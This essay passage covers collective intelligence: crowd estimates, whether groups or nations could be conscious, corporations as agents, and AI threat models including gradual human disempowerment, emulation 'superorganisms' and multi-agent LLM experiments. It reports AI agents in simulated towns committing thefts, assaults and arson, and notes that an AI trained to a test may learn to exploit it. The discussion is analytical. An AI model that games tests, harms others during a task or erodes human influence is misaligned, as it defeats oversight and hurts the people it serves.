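Large crowds can make good estimates without discussing anything, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the crowd's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then

(average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

A crowd's error is smaller than its members' typical error by exactly the amount they disagree. Connecting everyone might therefore make a crowd less useful by reducing that disagreement.

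Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students could revise each estimate over five rounds for a chance to earn money. Some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw all of them. When students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

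A made-up example shows why this matters. Four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

| | Estimates | Average | Members' average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing one another's answers | 70, 90, 130, 150 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| After | 102, 106, 114, 118 | 110 | 140 | 40 |

Everyone is now at least as close to the truth as before, including the person who said 90, who is a little closer. The average hasn't changed. But an outsider who saw the first set of answers would have known that the truth might be anywhere between 70 and 150, while the second set wrongly suggests that it is between 102 and 118. Lorenz and colleagues also found this narrowing, and the students became more confident.

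Social influence can also make crowds more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues reported that this happened when everyone had the same number of contacts, because people with good estimates changed them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the crowd moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. The internet has many such centres, so the design of a network seems to matter more than whether it connects people.

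### Could such a whole have experiences?

A group that solves problems well might still feel nothing. Whether it could have experiences depends partly on what gives a brain its experiences. Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. On this view, pain is a state that injury tends to cause and that makes someone want it to stop. If functionalists are right, it shouldn't matter what the system in that state is made of.

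In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined that the people of China agree to act out the workings of a human mind for an hour. Each of the billion people has a radio and follows simple instructions about when to signal the others, and together they control an artificial body. If the whole system has the same causal organisation as a person, functionalism seems to imply that it has the same experiences. Block thought it very doubtful that the system would feel anything.

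Block's imaginary nation is a problem for functionalists who rely on common sense, because it doesn't seem as if it would feel anything. But neither does a mass of neurons exchanging chemicals, and we know that it does feel. Even if Block's nation were conscious, that would give little support to the idea that humanity is, because his volunteers copy the organisation of a mind exactly, whereas people on the internet pursue their own purposes.

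Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that people are made entirely of physical matter. A materialist should be willing to grant consciousness to intelligent aliens built very differently from us. Schwitzgebel imagines one species whose thinking takes place in detachable limbs that signal to one another with light, and another whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If these beings can be conscious, consciousness doesn't require neurons or a body in one piece. It seems to depend instead on complex information processing, connected in the right way to the outside world. The United States has plenty of this. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country defends itself, monitors its own condition and responds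 to threats.

Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the country is conscious, since one could instead take the conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism. The argument does show that many of the usual reasons for denying that a nation is conscious, such as the distance between its parts, are prejudices about size and shape. Its weakest step is the comparison between the aliens' behaviour and the country's. We would call the aliens conscious because they talk and solve problems much as people do. But when the United States issues a statement, a few officials have understood the question and written the answer, so we don't need a further mind to explain the statement.

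In 2015 the French philosopher François Kammerer turned this sort of difference into a principle. It denies consciousness to a whole that behaves intelligently only because its conscious parts have thoughts about that whole. Soldiers, for example, defend the United States because they have an idea of the United States. The principle is narrower than the claim that nothing conscious can have conscious parts, which would be the simplest way to rule out a conscious nation. Hilary Putnam had once suggested something similar to that broader claim, and Block had shown the problem with it. Suppose tiny intelligent creatures in tiny spaceships gradually replaced the particles in your body and behaved exactly as the particles had. It would be odd if this ended your experiences. Kammerer's principle doesn't imply that it would, because the creatures need no idea of you to behave as they do.

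Kammerer's principle gives the right answer in both cases, but it isn't clear why it should be true. If the insects in an alien's head were clever enough to find out about the alien and decided to keep it going, the principle implies that the alien would stop being conscious, even if it carried on exactly as before. The principle seems better as a warning about evidence. When members act with the whole in mind, their own minds may explain everything that made the whole look conscious.

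In 2018 Christian List, one of the two philosophers behind the theory of group agency, tentatively argued that companies and states have no experiences, although he thinks they can be agents. He used the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, Φ, for how much its causal structure would lose if the system were cut in two where the cut mattered least. A system whose parts barely affect one another has a Φ close to zero. Cutting a group between its members would break only the links made by talk and messages, while any cut through the working part of a member's brain would destroy far more.

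According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. If each member's brain had a Φ of 50 and the group had a Φ of 2, the members would be conscious, and the group would not have even the faint experience that a low Φ would otherwise give it. The theory therefore rules out one mind containing another. List concluded that groups lack the moral claims that come from being able to suffer.

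The same rule has the strange consequence that if better communication ever raised the group's Φ to 51, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious, although each had changed only slightly. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the rule. The theory is also disputed. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a charge others thought unfair. List's conclusion looks safer than his argument for it, because the people in a group are so loosely connected that most other theories of consciousness give little reason to think the group feels anything.

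## Markets and corporations as agents

A company can be an agent whether or not it feels anything. When a manufacturer considers closing a factory, its accountants estimate the savings, its sales staff forecast demand, and its board weighs both against the company's strategy and votes. Managers then carry out the decision. The company therefore has beliefs, aims and a way of acting on both, as List and Pettit require of a group agent. Its directors and auditors also look for contradictions between its plans and its accounts.

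Companies can also change their aims. Nokia began in 1865 as a Finnish wood-pulp mill, later made rubber boots and cables, became the world's largest maker of mobile phones, and in 2014 sold its phone business to concentrate on network equipment. Legal status alone doesn't make a company an agent, though. A shell company that exists only to hold a bank account is a legal person, but it has no views apart from its owner's.

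A market has no such procedures. In 1945 the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why. This is functional coordination, but nobody decides how much tin the world should use, and the market has no official view that anyone could revise. The London Metal Exchange, where people trade tin, has a board and policies, but it is a company that runs a market.

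Some economists think this contrast is too sharp. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a web of contracts among people with conflicting interests, and compared its behaviour to that of a market. They were right that these interests conflict, but a company also has a procedure for settling conflicts well enough to act, and it can make a promise that binds people who voted against it. A customer can sue a company for breaking such a promise, but can't sue a market, such as the one for wheat.

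### Why rational people need not form a rational economy

Economists often model an economy's millions of consumers as a single "representative" consumer whose choices stand for the total. Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this shortcut has no sound justification, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational.

His main evidence was a theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1970s. Suppose each person *a* starts with some goods and has consistent preferences. At prices *p*, that person's excess demand *z*ₐ(*p*) is what they want to have minus what they already have. Adding everyone's excess demand gives the total, *Z*(*p*) = Σ*z*ₐ(*p*). Only three properties are sure to carry over from the individuals to the total:

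1. *Z* is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never causes a sudden jump.
2. *p* · *Z*(*p*) = 0, so the goods people want to buy are worth as much as those they want to sell.
3. *Z*(λ*p*) = *Z*(*p*) for any positive number λ, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these are the only restrictions. For any function with these three properties, we can invent an economy of rational consumers whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above a minimum that we can set as low as we like. An economy may therefore have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and it may not return to any of them after a disturbance.

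A group's combined purchases can also be inconsistent even when each member's purchases are consistent. If a rational shopper chooses one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she won't choose the second when she can afford the first. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference, and the combined purchases of just two people can break it.

Alice and Ben each have £12 to spend on apples and pears. Alice wants six pears and spends the rest on apples. Ben wants six apples and spends the rest on pears.

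| | Apples £1, pears £2 | Apples £2, pears £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice buys | 0 apples, 6 pears | 3 apples, 6 pears |
| Ben buys | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 0 pears |
| Together | 6 apples, 9 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

At the first prices, the pair spend £24 on six apples and nine pears, though nine apples and six pears would have cost only £21. At the second prices, they spend £24 on nine apples and six pears, though six apples and nine pears would have cost only £21. A single shopper who did this would contradict herself, because she would have picked each basket over the other. But Alice and Ben are each consistent, because each has more money left when the fruit they insist on is cheap, and spends it on the other fruit.

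The total also depends on who has the money. At the second prices, moving £3 from Alice to Ben changes their joint purchases from nine apples and six pears to seven and a half apples and nine pears, although they still spend £24. Changing taxes or benefits may therefore change the "representative" that a government was using to predict the effects.

Even when a representative consumer matches a group's total purchases, its preferences can differ from those of the group's members. Kirman describes a numerical example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which the representative prefers one situation to another but everyone it represents prefers the second. This can happen because economists fit the representative to total purchases, which don't show who gets what.

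Assuming that people are much alike doesn't avoid these problems. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that total demand can behave just as badly when everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income. Differences between people can help, because if consumers with odd habits change their purchases abruptly but at different prices, total demand still changes smoothly. The theorem therefore shows what an economy of rational people might do, and real economies may be much more orderly. But even an orderly economy need not resemble a rational person. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that total demand is well behaved if preferences are spread out widely enough and people keep within their budgets, whether or not they choose rationally.

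Jackson and Yariv later showed, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, that one agent can inherit the structure of a population's preferences only if the members' utility functions are linear in what they receive. This condition is restrictive because it rules out the common assumption that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last.

Treating an economy as one person can also lead economists to attribute to it a psychology that nobody in it has. In American data, total consumption responded less to changes in income than economists expected of a single consumer who plans ahead. Some tried to explain this by giving the consumer a more complicated view of the future. Kirman cites a simpler model by Richard Clarida, in which people differ only in age and save for retirement. Their total consumption roughly matches the observed pattern, though none of them plans in a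 complicated way.

These results resemble the discursive dilemma, in which individually consistent judges reach inconsistent verdicts as a group. But a court can notice the contradiction and change how it votes, whereas nobody in the fruit market has the job of checking whether the combined choices are consistent. The lack of such a check is a better reason to deny that markets are agents than the inconsistency itself, since people are agents and also make inconsistent choices.

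### An economy that hungers for energy

Some writers compare the economy to an organism with an appetite. In a 2020 article, "Economics for the Future – Beyond the Superorganism", Hagens argued that people, companies and nations all seek financial surplus, that surplus depends on energy, and that most energy comes from fossil fuels. The combined result, he wrote, is a "mindless, energy hungry" superorganism. Biologists use that word for groups whose parts cooperate with hardly any conflict, so it fits competing companies poorly. Hagens calls the system mindless, so he isn't claiming that it is a group agent.

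Ordinary economics already predicts that people will use more energy when it gets cheaper. Hagens's picture adds the stronger prediction that the system will consume whatever energy it can get, so savings in one place lead to more use elsewhere and societies won't choose to use less. The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed something similar in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

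We can test this prediction. If a car needs half as much fuel per mile, its owner uses less fuel overall unless she drives at least twice as far. Studies of driving usually find that extra travel cancels well under half of the saving. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues suggested that across a whole economy, more than half of the saving may be lost, but not all of it. Britain's energy use has fallen since the mid-2000s while its economy has grown, partly because it imports goods that other countries use energy to make. World energy use has kept rising. Hagens is right that efficiency alone is unlikely to bring consumption down quickly, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that nothing can limit demand for energy.

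Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on global risks, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 conversation with Hagens. He suggested that the world economy already behaves rather like a misaligned AI, because it pursues growth at the expense of things people value, and that AI will mostly speed it up. AI could then do harm even if every system does exactly what its user asks. A company might use an obedient AI to find oil more cheaply. But the ordinary account of pollution predicts this harm too, because the company profits from the oil while other people suffer much of the damage. That account also suggests remedies, such as a carbon tax, which are easier to miss when people picture the economy as a runaway organism.

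### Corporations as slow AI

In a talk in December 2017, the British science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. He said corporations pursue profit and growth in much the same way. They can last for centuries, replacing their human parts as they go.

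This claim is more plausible than the one about the economy, since companies can be agents. If it is true, replacing a company's executives should also seldom change its behaviour. American tobacco companies, for example, publicly disputed the dangers of smoking from the 1950s to the 1990s, under several generations of managers. But each new manager faced the same lawsuits and the same shareholders, so ordinary incentives explain the companies' behaviour equally well. Stross's comparison would explain more than incentives do if companies often pursued aims that none of their owners, managers or workers had any reason to pursue. That is possible, since a court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, but nobody has shown that it is common.

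The word "slow" also leaves out that a company's parts are people who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and who each have values besides the company's profit. An AI with a single goal has no such parts to restrain it.

In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems that process information and coordinate millions of people through rules and norms. Here "AI" means a way of processing information, which does not require a goal.

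Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that all three systems process more information than people can because they reduce the world to narrow inputs and then look for patterns in them. A market uses prices, a bureaucracy uses the entries on its forms, and a computer uses bits. Danzig draws lessons about machines from the long experience with markets and bureaucracies.

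Given this mechanism, such systems will probably miss whatever their inputs leave out, and people who want to deceive them will probably tamper with the inputs. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Incentives explain why Volkswagen wanted to cheat, and Danzig's account helps explain how it could, because regulators had reduced a car's pollution to its results in a standard test. By the same reasoning, an AI trained to score well on a test may learn to exploit the test.

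Danzig's comparison is therefore the most useful of these, and it doesn't depend on markets having aims. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* likewise compares AI with markets and bureaucracies but dismisses stories about markets suddenly becoming self-aware.

### How people could gradually lose influence

In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. The argument has five steps:

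1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need human minds to carry them, so an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at this work, organisations gain by replacing them.
3. Organisations that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
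4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. People who earn less have less influence over the government that might protect them, and a culture produced largely by AI may persuade them not to object.

*Position*, Kulveit and colleagues' version for the machine-learning conference ICML, strengthens the first step by claiming that human participation is the only reason social systems have stayed aligned with human interests.

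That seems too strong. Many countries spend a great deal on people too old or ill to work, because of affection, moral belief and pensioners' voting power as well as economic need. Oil states provide some evidence for a weaker version. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, and in 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on citizens probably helps keep governments responsive, but established institutions can also help.

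Step 2 doesn't require AI to work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants make these teams more productive but also pull their work away from human values, the teams could displace people working alone while a person still appears to be in charge.

The third step is a claim about selection, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose 100 equally large companies share an economy. Ninety keep people in charge of important decisions and grow by 2% a year, while the other ten hand these decisions to AI and grow by 10%. After 30 years the ten have about 52% of the economy, and after 50 years about 83%. This happens without any company changing its policy or reproducing, and without the economy having aims of its own. It is selection by growth, much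 like the selection by survival that Doolittle proposed for Gaia.

Feedback could speed this up. If the fast-growing companies use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, their advantage grows, and so does their ability to lobby. But if the government taxes or regulates away the difference in growth, the ten companies keep their original 10%. The argument therefore depends on how much of an advantage companies gain by removing people and whether the institutions that could offset it keep working.

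Some supporters describe the process as if the institutions had minds. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wrote that "memeplexes/superagents", clusters of ideas that spread together, are already largely developing advanced AI, and gave the example of patriotism, which makes people feel that their nation must win the race. We can explain this without a superagent. People who believe in the race are more likely to join AI companies and raise money for them, and the companies' success then makes the belief seem more reasonable.

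A society can depend heavily on AI without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People whose hospitals can't run without AI would not meet this definition as long as they could still change what the AI does and who controls it.

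### Objections and replies

One of the most detailed critiques is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own the companies, land and computers, and would receive the income from these. AI systems might earn nothing, or spend all their earnings on the computing power they run on. Governments could also tax those earnings. Davidson concludes that the likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a few still in control, rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

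Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so this answer relies more on the state. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but someone who lives only on investments may not be able to recover from losing them, as someone who can still work could.

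Another reader objected to the example of the king because English kings lost power partly through open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This counts against the idea that power is always lost peacefully, but Kulveit needed the example only to show that someone can hold a formal title without real control.

Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would let competition strip them of power. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, he argues, and they would face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. In a single round each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but in a repeated game each can punish the other later. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side per round, mutual racing 1, and racing against a restrained rival 5. If racing once ends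 cooperation for good, and δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, restraint pays when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

or when δ is at least 0.5. Davidson's answer is reasonable if the rivals expect to keep facing each other. If a brief lead might let one side win for good, δ could be much lower, and restraint might fail. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that the rivals would also have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, and that some leaders might accept a century of wealth and power even if their AI took over afterwards.

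Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others that adapt their models, sell assistants that flatter users and play down long-term risks. People adopt ideologies that justify handing more decisions to AI. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Even so, he guessed, based on judgement rather than a model, that disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

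In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics answer a concern about one system by pointing to another. When he says people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may stop responding to people, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. He thinks each answer is reasonable by itself but overlooks the shared cause, which is that all these systems need people less.

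The size of this effect depends on how closely the failures are linked. If the economy, the state and culture each had a 30% chance of failing people, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 2.7%. If they always failed together, it would be 30%. Kulveit gives good reasons to expect some link, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a legal identity through "A-corps", corporations that AI systems run and people own. It answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This answer is good only if elected governments can still act against the companies that generate most of their revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

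Critics also argue that better AI would remove the problem. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would do so. Kulveit responds to this kind of argument that powerful models will probably come from companies or governments and will serve those institutions' interests. Corrigibility would help if ordinary people could do the correcting, but a perfectly corrigible AI run by an unresponsive ministry would make that ministry more effective.

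Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also form movements, change their minds about technologies and resist pressure, so he expects serious conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. He uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause, which might come before the technology does.

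This is a fair criticism, because a model with only reinforcing feedback will predict a runaway process almost whatever the facts are. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they gave more attention to why this might fail than to how it might succeed. Jedlička's point is also limited, because some of the strongest forms of resistance, such as strikes, work because employers and governments need people's labour, and AI could weaken them by reducing that need.

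The same problem affects Davidson's suggestion that we can wait to address gradual disempowerment until it starts, when we will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. A slow process gives people time to learn, but if the argument is right, they also lose bargaining power as the evidence accumulates. Workers who could win a law through a general strike today might no longer be able to by the time everyone agrees the law is necessary.

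## Populations of copied AI agents as colonies

Anyone who controls a trained AI model can run many copies of it at once. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware. If this continued for a decade, ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today. Copies of one model are even more alike than the cells of a body, which might suggest that they would cooperate as cells do.

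### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers how copying might affect a population of "emulations", programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Many of the advantages he listed depend on emulations accepting deletion. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete that copy and start a fresh one. To take invented numbers, if a worker produces £10 an hour at its best but averages £4 over a day that includes tiredness and sleep, a computer running only fresh copies would produce two and a half times as much. The employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep those that learned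 best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

Deletion would also keep motives stable. Experience can change a copy's values, but an employer could test a saved state thoroughly and replace each copy with a fresh one from that state before its values drifted. Any number of workers could then share the same motives and solve collective action problems without law. For example, if a very productive emulation copies itself freely, the extra copies drive down wages and its developer earns little. Self-interested copies might multiply anyway unless a court stopped them, but members of a superorganism would hold back because they want the group to profit.

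Shulman argued that competition would favour such groups. People would keep making emulations until wages fell to the cost of running one. In the example above, a superorganism could pay up to £10 an hour for a computer, and emulations that produce only £4 an hour could not match that price. A government could forbid the practice, but a country that allowed it might grow so fast that others gave in. Superorganisms could also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagined a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for self-interested individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses on new hardware.

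He thought two rival states could staff joint inspection teams with copies that each side trusted, which might make a treaty on dangerous technology enforceable. He also warned that the same methods could support a permanent dictatorship, with loyal copies watching every citizen.

The argument gives too little weight to the risks of uniformity. Copies share weaknesses as well as motives, so a deception that works on one may work on all. In the 1840s much of Ireland depended on a single variety of potato, which farmers grew from pieces of tuber, and one disease destroyed most of the crop. A superorganism could protect itself by keeping several lineages, but it would lose some of the agreement that made it strong.

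### From a shared origin to shared aims

Shulman expected employers to choose people to copy who had suitable values, such as a soldier willing to die for her country, or suitable beliefs about survival. He did not claim that copying alone makes emulations care about one another. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and a copy can preserve it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that someone would survive being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere as an exact copy, and slightly fewer leaned the other way. But Shulman pointed out that such views concern a person's "copy-descendants", not "copy-siblings", who come from the same original.

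Copies of an AI model that run at the same time are usually siblings. In an invented example, 101 of them work on separate tasks, and one has only a 5% chance of success. If it gives up and hands over its computing time, each of the other 100 becomes 2 percentage points more likely to succeed. What that copy values can therefore make a large difference to how many tasks the group is expected to complete.

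| What the copy values | Loss from giving up | Gain from giving up | Net change in expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run equally | 0.05 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | +1.95 |
| Only its own run | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

A copy should give up if it values every run, but carry on if it values only its own. The 101 selfish copies have the same motive in the sense that runners who all want to win a race do. Each copy wants "my run" to succeed, but those words refer to a different run for each one.

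A little concern for others would be enough here. If the copy gives each other run a weight *w* compared with its own, it should give up when 2*w* is greater than 0.05, which means when *w* is above 0.025. Even selfish copies would agree to the sacrifice before they knew which of them had to make it, because if each were equally likely to be chosen, each would gain 1.95/101, or about 1.9 percentage points, on average. But once the chosen copy learned that it had to make the sacrifice, it would have a reason to break the agreement.

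Shulman answered that an emulation that cares equally about its future copies will want to train them to care equally about one another. A company could train copies of an AI model the same way. Their cooperation would then come from the training rather than the copying, because the company could just as easily make a thousand copies that compete with one another.

An emulation of a human would probably also inherit a fear of death, whereas a language model may have no wish to keep a particular run going. Lacking that wish would make it easier for the model to accept deletion, but would not make it care whether other runs succeed.

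### Clones that form no colony

Aphids show that even identical genes don't guarantee a superorganism. For much of the year, females of most species produce daughters without mating, so one aphid can soon have hundreds of genetically identical descendants on a plant. But of roughly 5,000 known species, only several dozen have soldiers, which attack predators at great risk to themselves. In the others, members of a clone mostly feed side by side without dividing labour, though many release a scent that warns their neighbours of danger.

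A gene for helping can spread in a clone, as in the cells of a body, only if the other members gain more offspring than the helper loses. Identical genes don't make that gain large. An aphid feeding on an open leaf has no nest to defend and can often do little against a ladybird. Nearly all the aphid species with soldiers belong to groups that form galls, hollow plant growths in which a clone shares food and shelter and a few defenders can protect everyone.

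Genetically identical aphids can also behave differently depending on whether they live with their own clone. In 2001 Patrick Abbot, James Withgott and Nancy Moran reported that in one gall-forming species, aphids often moved into the galls of other clones, where they did less to defend the gall and matured faster.

Natural selection has shaped soldier aphids to serve their clone, the group of genetically identical aphids they belong to. Copies of an AI model lack this reason to help one another, and need not care about one another unless their training or instructions lead them to.

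### Towns populated by one model

In 2026 the New York company Emergence AI simulated towns of AI agents, and in some towns every agent was a copy of the same model. According to Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026), the agents had no common goal. Each had its own tasks and needed energy for them, which it could get peacefully or by stealing.

Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* gives results from five worlds that were meant to run for 15 days. The ten agents in the all-Grok world attempted dozens of thefts, committed more than 100 assaults and six arsons, and were all dead within four days. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those running on GPT-5 Mini committed two, but neglected their own survival and died within a week. Origo reports no crimes in the world where every agent ran on Claude.

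Agents with separate tasks came into conflict even though they shared a model. The differences between models are harder to interpret because each model was tested in only one world, which isn't enough to tell how much was due to chance.

Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, reports that teams of 50 agents with that goal failed after sinking into bureaucracy.

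### Conventions among language models

Coordination is easier to study when the agents' interests don't conflict. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models could settle on a shared name for something without central direction. The experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, usually involved 24 copies of one model. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and the instructions did not mention a wider population.

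With each of the four models, the whole population settled on one convention. Three did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. Small early successes spread until one option dominated, as with the ants' scent trails.

The researchers also found that a group can be biased even when its members, tested alone, are not. When copies of Llama-3.1 could choose only Q or M, they started with almost no preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But by the third game, an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, returned to M about 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Repeated interactions amplified this asymmetry until the population favoured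 M. Safety tests on a single copy could miss such a bias, because it appears only after the agents have built up different memories.

In another experiment, the researchers added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% result came from a population of 48, so one such agent was enough. This supports the worry about uniformity in Shulman's superorganisms, at least for some models.

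Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the result might be an artefact, because the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also considered it trivial that an agent repeats a word that has just worked, since the game's rules encourage this.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that the population would never agree if every agent stuck to its first success, because different pairs first succeed with different letters. When asked how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one, so they did not seem to be following a remembered script for populations. Such a script also would not explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention.

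The reply is convincing about the group's dynamics, but it can't rule out that training taught each model how to play against a partner. The experiment also made agreement fairly easy, because both players always gained from matching and an agent that adopted another's letter gave up only the habit of using its own. The experiment therefore shows functional coordination, but it gives no reason to think that copies would make sacrifices for one another or that the population was a group agent.

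### SwarmWorld and coordination through objects

AI agents can also coordinate by stigmergy, as termites do when they build. In August 2026 Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler published SwarmWorld, a simulation developed at MIT. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, it places 200 language-model agents on a map of 72 by 54 squares, with raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae. Pollution, droughts and storms periodically strike the map. All the agents start as equals and have one long-term task, which is to develop materials and devices that make the environment more resilient.

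A device stays where an agent builds it and keeps running its program, so later agents can copy or improve it. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Without talking to the first agent, another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two.

The researchers compared four conditions.

| Condition | Shared map | Messages, teaching and trade | Copying others' programs |
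|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | Yes | No | Yes |
| No explicit culture | Yes | No | No |
| Isolated search | No, 100 agents in 100 separate worlds | No | No |

In one test, the researchers removed all the agents and left the devices to withstand a series of disasters. Devices from the shared world without explicit culture, which had no messages or copied programs, scored 0.0446 on average. This was about 25% higher than the 0.0356 for isolated search, even though the researchers had picked the best isolated result on each measure from 100 worlds. Agents in the shared world could still notice when materials ran low or a new machine appeared, so they could adjust to what others had built.

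Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers as calling the result "a bounded form of swarm advantage". The advantage matters most when agents have to build and maintain many technologies together. Envisioning notes that agents searching in isolation remained competitive for the single strongest device. The scores also come from simulated disasters, so we can't use the 25% advantage to predict how much a real project would gain.

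Some agents explored while others stayed near the devices and maintained them, although nobody had assigned these roles. This resembles the division of labour in a colony, but the agents switched roles as needs changed. Unlike the split between queen and workers, these roles did not affect who left descendants. The agents cooperated because the researchers had given them all the same task.

Traces also help only if later agents use them. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) describes three agents that together maintained lasting texts in a shared store. The stored text gradually decayed, so they had to keep rereading and rewriting whatever they wanted to preserve. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents in a project called the Village that kept exhaustive records but seldom reread them, and so had to relearn lessons they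 had already written down. An ant responds to a scent trail when it meets one, but an AI agent may never open the document that would help it.

### Intelligence as a society

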